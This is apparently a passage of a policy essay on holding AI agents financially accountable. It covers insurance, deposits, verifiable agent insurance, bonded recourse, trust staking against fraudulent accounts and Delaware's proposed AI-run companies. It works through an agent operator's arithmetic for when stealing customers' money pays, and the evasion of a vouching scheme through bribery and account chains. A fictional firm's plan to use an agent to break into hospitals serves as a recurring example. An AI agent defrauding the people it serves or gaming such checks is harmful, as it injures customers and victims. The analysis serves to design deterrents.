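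This works only if the insurer can tell whether the guarantor checks applicants properly. Otherwise it must charge every guarantor the same, so a fully insured guarantor has no reason to check and the premium stays at $1 million. Shavell notes that an insurer can easily verify that a company has installed a safety device, but may not know how well it trains its staff. Checking applicants is more like training, because an insurer can see from the file that an interview took place, but not whether the interviewer asked difficult questions. The insurer would also have to estimate how much a check reduces the risk, with little experience of such harms.

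Insurance can even make a guarantor less careful. Shavell gives the example of someone with $200,000 who faces a possible $1 million liability and pays $30,000 for $500,000 of cover. An accident would bankrupt him with or without the policy, but after paying the premium he has only $170,000 left to lose. If insurers can't observe how careful people are, a minimum-asset rule may therefore work better, despite the people it excludes. Compulsory insurance also excludes people who can't afford the premium. A company may be able to borrow against its expected profits to pay it, but this is harder for a volunteer or a student.

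Insurance is poorly suited to dealing with bribed guarantors. A contract that covers conduct against public policy may be void, so an insurer could refuse to pay if a guarantor knowingly signed for a criminal. A law could require the insurer to compensate the victims first and then recover the money from the guarantor, but the insurer would charge honest guarantors more to cover that risk. Criminal penalties are the more obvious remedy when a corrupt guarantor has no money, since he can still go to prison.

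### When an agent can change its name

Some recent designs apply these ideas to AI agents that work for strangers. A good reputation can act as a stake because an agent that loses it also loses future business, but the size of that loss depends on how easily the agent can start again. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) gives a mathematical model of an agent's choice between spending effort on good service to keep its reputation and cheating its customers once, then starting again with a worse reputation or a new identity. In the model, an agent with better ratings and a longer record attracts more work.

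Suppose an agent earns its owner a profit of $3,000 a month and holds $20,000 of customers' money at any time. A new identity costs $50, and it takes four months to rebuild the business, with no profit in the meantime. Stealing the money costs the owner

4 × $3,000 + $50 = $12,050,

which is less than the $20,000 he gains. If rebuilding took a year, stealing would cost him $36,050 and he would do better to stay honest. Reputation can also increase the temptation, because customers entrust more money to an agent with a good record.

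A deposit can deter fraud even when an identity is cheap. If the owner also had to forfeit a $10,000 deposit, stealing would cost him $22,050, more than he would gain. But an honest owner has to put up the same deposit, which costs him $100 a month if he borrows the money at 12 per cent a year. Gatta and colleagues find that such costs can affect how much effort an honest agent puts into its work. A deposit large enough to stop every fraud might drive honest agents with small profits out of the market.

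### Paying out when an agent breaks a promise

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the company running an agent deposit its own money to back specific promises about what the agent will do. Despite the name, the scheme involves no conventional insurer or outside guarantor. Hua and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms, which generally capped the companies' liability at 12 months of fees.

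Suppose a company promises that its email assistant will write only to addresses on an approved list. It deposits 1 ETH, a unit of the Ethereum blockchain's currency, and agrees to pay 0.1 ETH for each proven violation. Software records the assistant's actions and publishes short codes calculated from the records, so that later changes to them are detectable. If the assistant emails a stranger, the user posts a small bond and files a claim. An independent verifier then checks the records against the promise. If the claim succeeds, the user gets 0.1 ETH and the bond back. If it fails, the company gets the bond. A company that doesn't produce its records within three days loses automatically, so it can't win by hiding evidence.

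Hua and colleagues tested the system on three collections of agent tasks. It detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. After they changed the agents' software to record permissions and other relevant facts in a standard form, the detection rate rose to 79.8 per cent and the false-positive rate rose from 6.7 to 7.4 per cent. Under the stake condition described earlier, a company that could gain $60,000 from a violation would need to risk at least $94,000 at the lower detection rate and $75,000 at the higher one, assuming that a user always filed a claim.

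False positives could be expensive for honest companies. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and breaks a promise in 50 of them. At the higher detection rate, the system would catch about 40 violations but wrongly flag about 70 of the other 950 tasks. If users filed claims on all 1,000, most of the payouts would be undeserved. The bond discourages speculative claims, but a user who learned which harmless tasks the verifier tends to flag could file claims on those.

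The system handles only promises that software can check against the records, so it could enforce a list of approved email addresses but not a promise to use good judgement. It also relies on the company to install the recording software correctly, which a company planning a crime would not do. The deposit in this example covers ten claims, so if a faulty update made the assistant email strangers in 1,000 sessions, the other 990 users would have to wait for the company to add money.

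*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this shortage by letting an agent act only if the bond covers the maximum payout under the agreement. The agent's operator or an outside guarantor can post the bond. If an agent deletes too much of a database, for example, the system first restores a backup and then pays for the remaining loss. In tests on a database, the system reduced uncompensated harm by about 50 percentage points compared with permissions and local repairs alone. A conventional arrangement in which a trusted company holds the money covered just as much of the loss.

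Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude data leaks, irreversible transfers and harm with no upper limit from the bond's coverage, because nobody can repair them or reliably price them in advance. This makes the bond credible for a deleted database, but leaves out the theft of hospital records that Northmoor, the fictional firm, plans to carry out by breaking into hospitals.

### A proposal to make vouchers pay

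Carroll (2026), in *Economic Trust Staking as an Access Control Mechanism*, proposes a scheme closer to a traditional guarantee. The company Percival Labs published the proposal on the day Anthropic announced it had found 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Customers who wanted more than basic access to a model would deposit money and find existing members to vouch for them. Ordinary access would require one such member, and the highest level would require five trusted ones. If a customer misused the model, the members who vouched for them would lose part of their own deposits and some of their standing. Different developers could use the same trust scores, so a customer expelled by one would find it harder to move to another.

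Carroll estimates that 24,000 accounts would put at least $2.4 million at risk, or $100 each. A large developer that wanted to copy a competitor's model could probably afford this. The rules would also limit the loss from any one decision to half of a deposit, and a first offence would bring only a warning and a lower score. If the rule on first offences applied to copying, an attacker who used each account until its first warning would lose no money. Without that rule, the maximum loss would be $1.2 million.

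Carroll relies more on the difficulty of finding 24,000 different people to vouch, which he considers practically impossible. But the published requirements don't limit how many accounts one member can vouch for. The scheme would forbid circles in which members vouch for each other, but not the chains that Douceur described, in which each false account admits more. Limits on how quickly scores can rise would slow an attacker down. The attacker could also bribe real members. Even if the whole $100 belonged to the member vouching, the certainty of losing $50 would not deter someone offered $60.

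Larger deposits would make bribery more expensive, but they would also exclude poorer users and make wrong decisions more serious. Carroll tries to guard against these with random juries, a 75 per cent majority, appeals and 14 days to present evidence. These protections are reasonable when people's money is at stake, but they are too slow to stop an attack by themselves. DeepSeek's July campaign made its 12 million exchanges with Claude in about two weeks, so a developer would still have to suspend suspicious accounts before the jury decided who should pay.

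### Delaware's companies run by AI

All these schemes depend on who legally owns the stake. An owner can limit its losses by placing a company with little money between itself and the harm. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes a new type of company whose daily business an AI agent would run. Nay heads Norm Ai, the company leading the project's work with industry, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), the legislature has not yet considered the bill and returns in January 2027.

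Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, each artificial intelligence company (AIC) would have one owner. The owner would be liable for the AIC's debts only if the owner failed to give it enough capital or used it for fraud or a wilful violation of law. The Secretary of State would set the minimum capital. The AIC would need at least that much in cash, and its assets would have to exceed its debts by more than that amount.

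Suppose the minimum is $250,000. A security company with $50 million forms an AIC to test hospital networks, and the agent accidentally damages the systems of a hospital that never hired it, causing a $20 million loss. If the owner's protection holds, the hospital can recover $250,000, or 1.25 per cent of its loss. If the security company had run the agent itself, the hospital could have sought the full $20 million.

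The arrangement also changes how careful the owner is likely to be. Suppose it could have spent $20,000 on tests that cut the risk of this accident from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Running the agent directly, it would have saved an average of $180,000 in liability. With the AIC in between, it saves only

0.009 × $250,000 = $2,250,

so the tests are no longer worth the money. Frank Burns, a Delaware state representative, makes a similar point without the arithmetic. Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026) quotes him as saying that the protection would "encourage riskier models to be used".

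The owner's protection would have limits. The draft's definition of a wilful violation includes conduct that someone should have known was illegal. Companies admitted to the programme can still be liable for civil damages for their own acts. An AIC must also have "sufficient capital for the businesses in which it is engaged". A court might decide that $250,000 was not sufficient for testing hospital networks and make the owner pay the rest, or it might decide that the AIC needed only enough to pay its ordinary bills.

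Northmoor's owner would lose this protection if a court found that he had planned the break-in. But the AIC's direct owner would have to be a Delaware company, and he could use Northmoor for that purpose. If Northmoor had only $50,000, the hospital would still have to overcome Northmoor's own limited liability and then collect from its owner, who is abroad.

Patibanda-Sanchez denies that the aim is to protect wrongdoers. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* quotes her as saying that the state wants to define "where exactly liability lands". She and Nay argue that victims could sue an identifiable company that has capital and a log of its activities, and that businesses would otherwise run such agents offshore. A committee including the attorney general would decide which companies to admit, and officials could suspend an AIC that caused trouble. Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University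 of Georgia, told WHYY that the state had no overall plan for dealing with the harm such companies might cause.

Owners can already protect themselves with an ordinary limited liability company, according to a comparison quoted by Spotlight Delaware. Delaware set no minimum capital for ordinary corporations when Shavell wrote in 1986, so an AIC with a substantial minimum could leave victims better off than a shell company would. The lack of a human manager may be a more important difference, because a manager who orders a break-in risks prosecution and his own savings, while an AI agent has no liberty or money to lose. The draft would presume that the agent intended what it did, which could help a hospital win its case against the AIC but wouldn't increase the money the AIC has to pay the hospital.

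Delaware could base the minimum on the harm each AIC might do, or require the owner to guarantee the AIC's debts up to a stated amount. In the hospital example, the owner would need to have about $2.2 million at stake for the $20,000 tests to pay for themselves. If the accident happened anyway, the hospital would still be about $17.8 million short.
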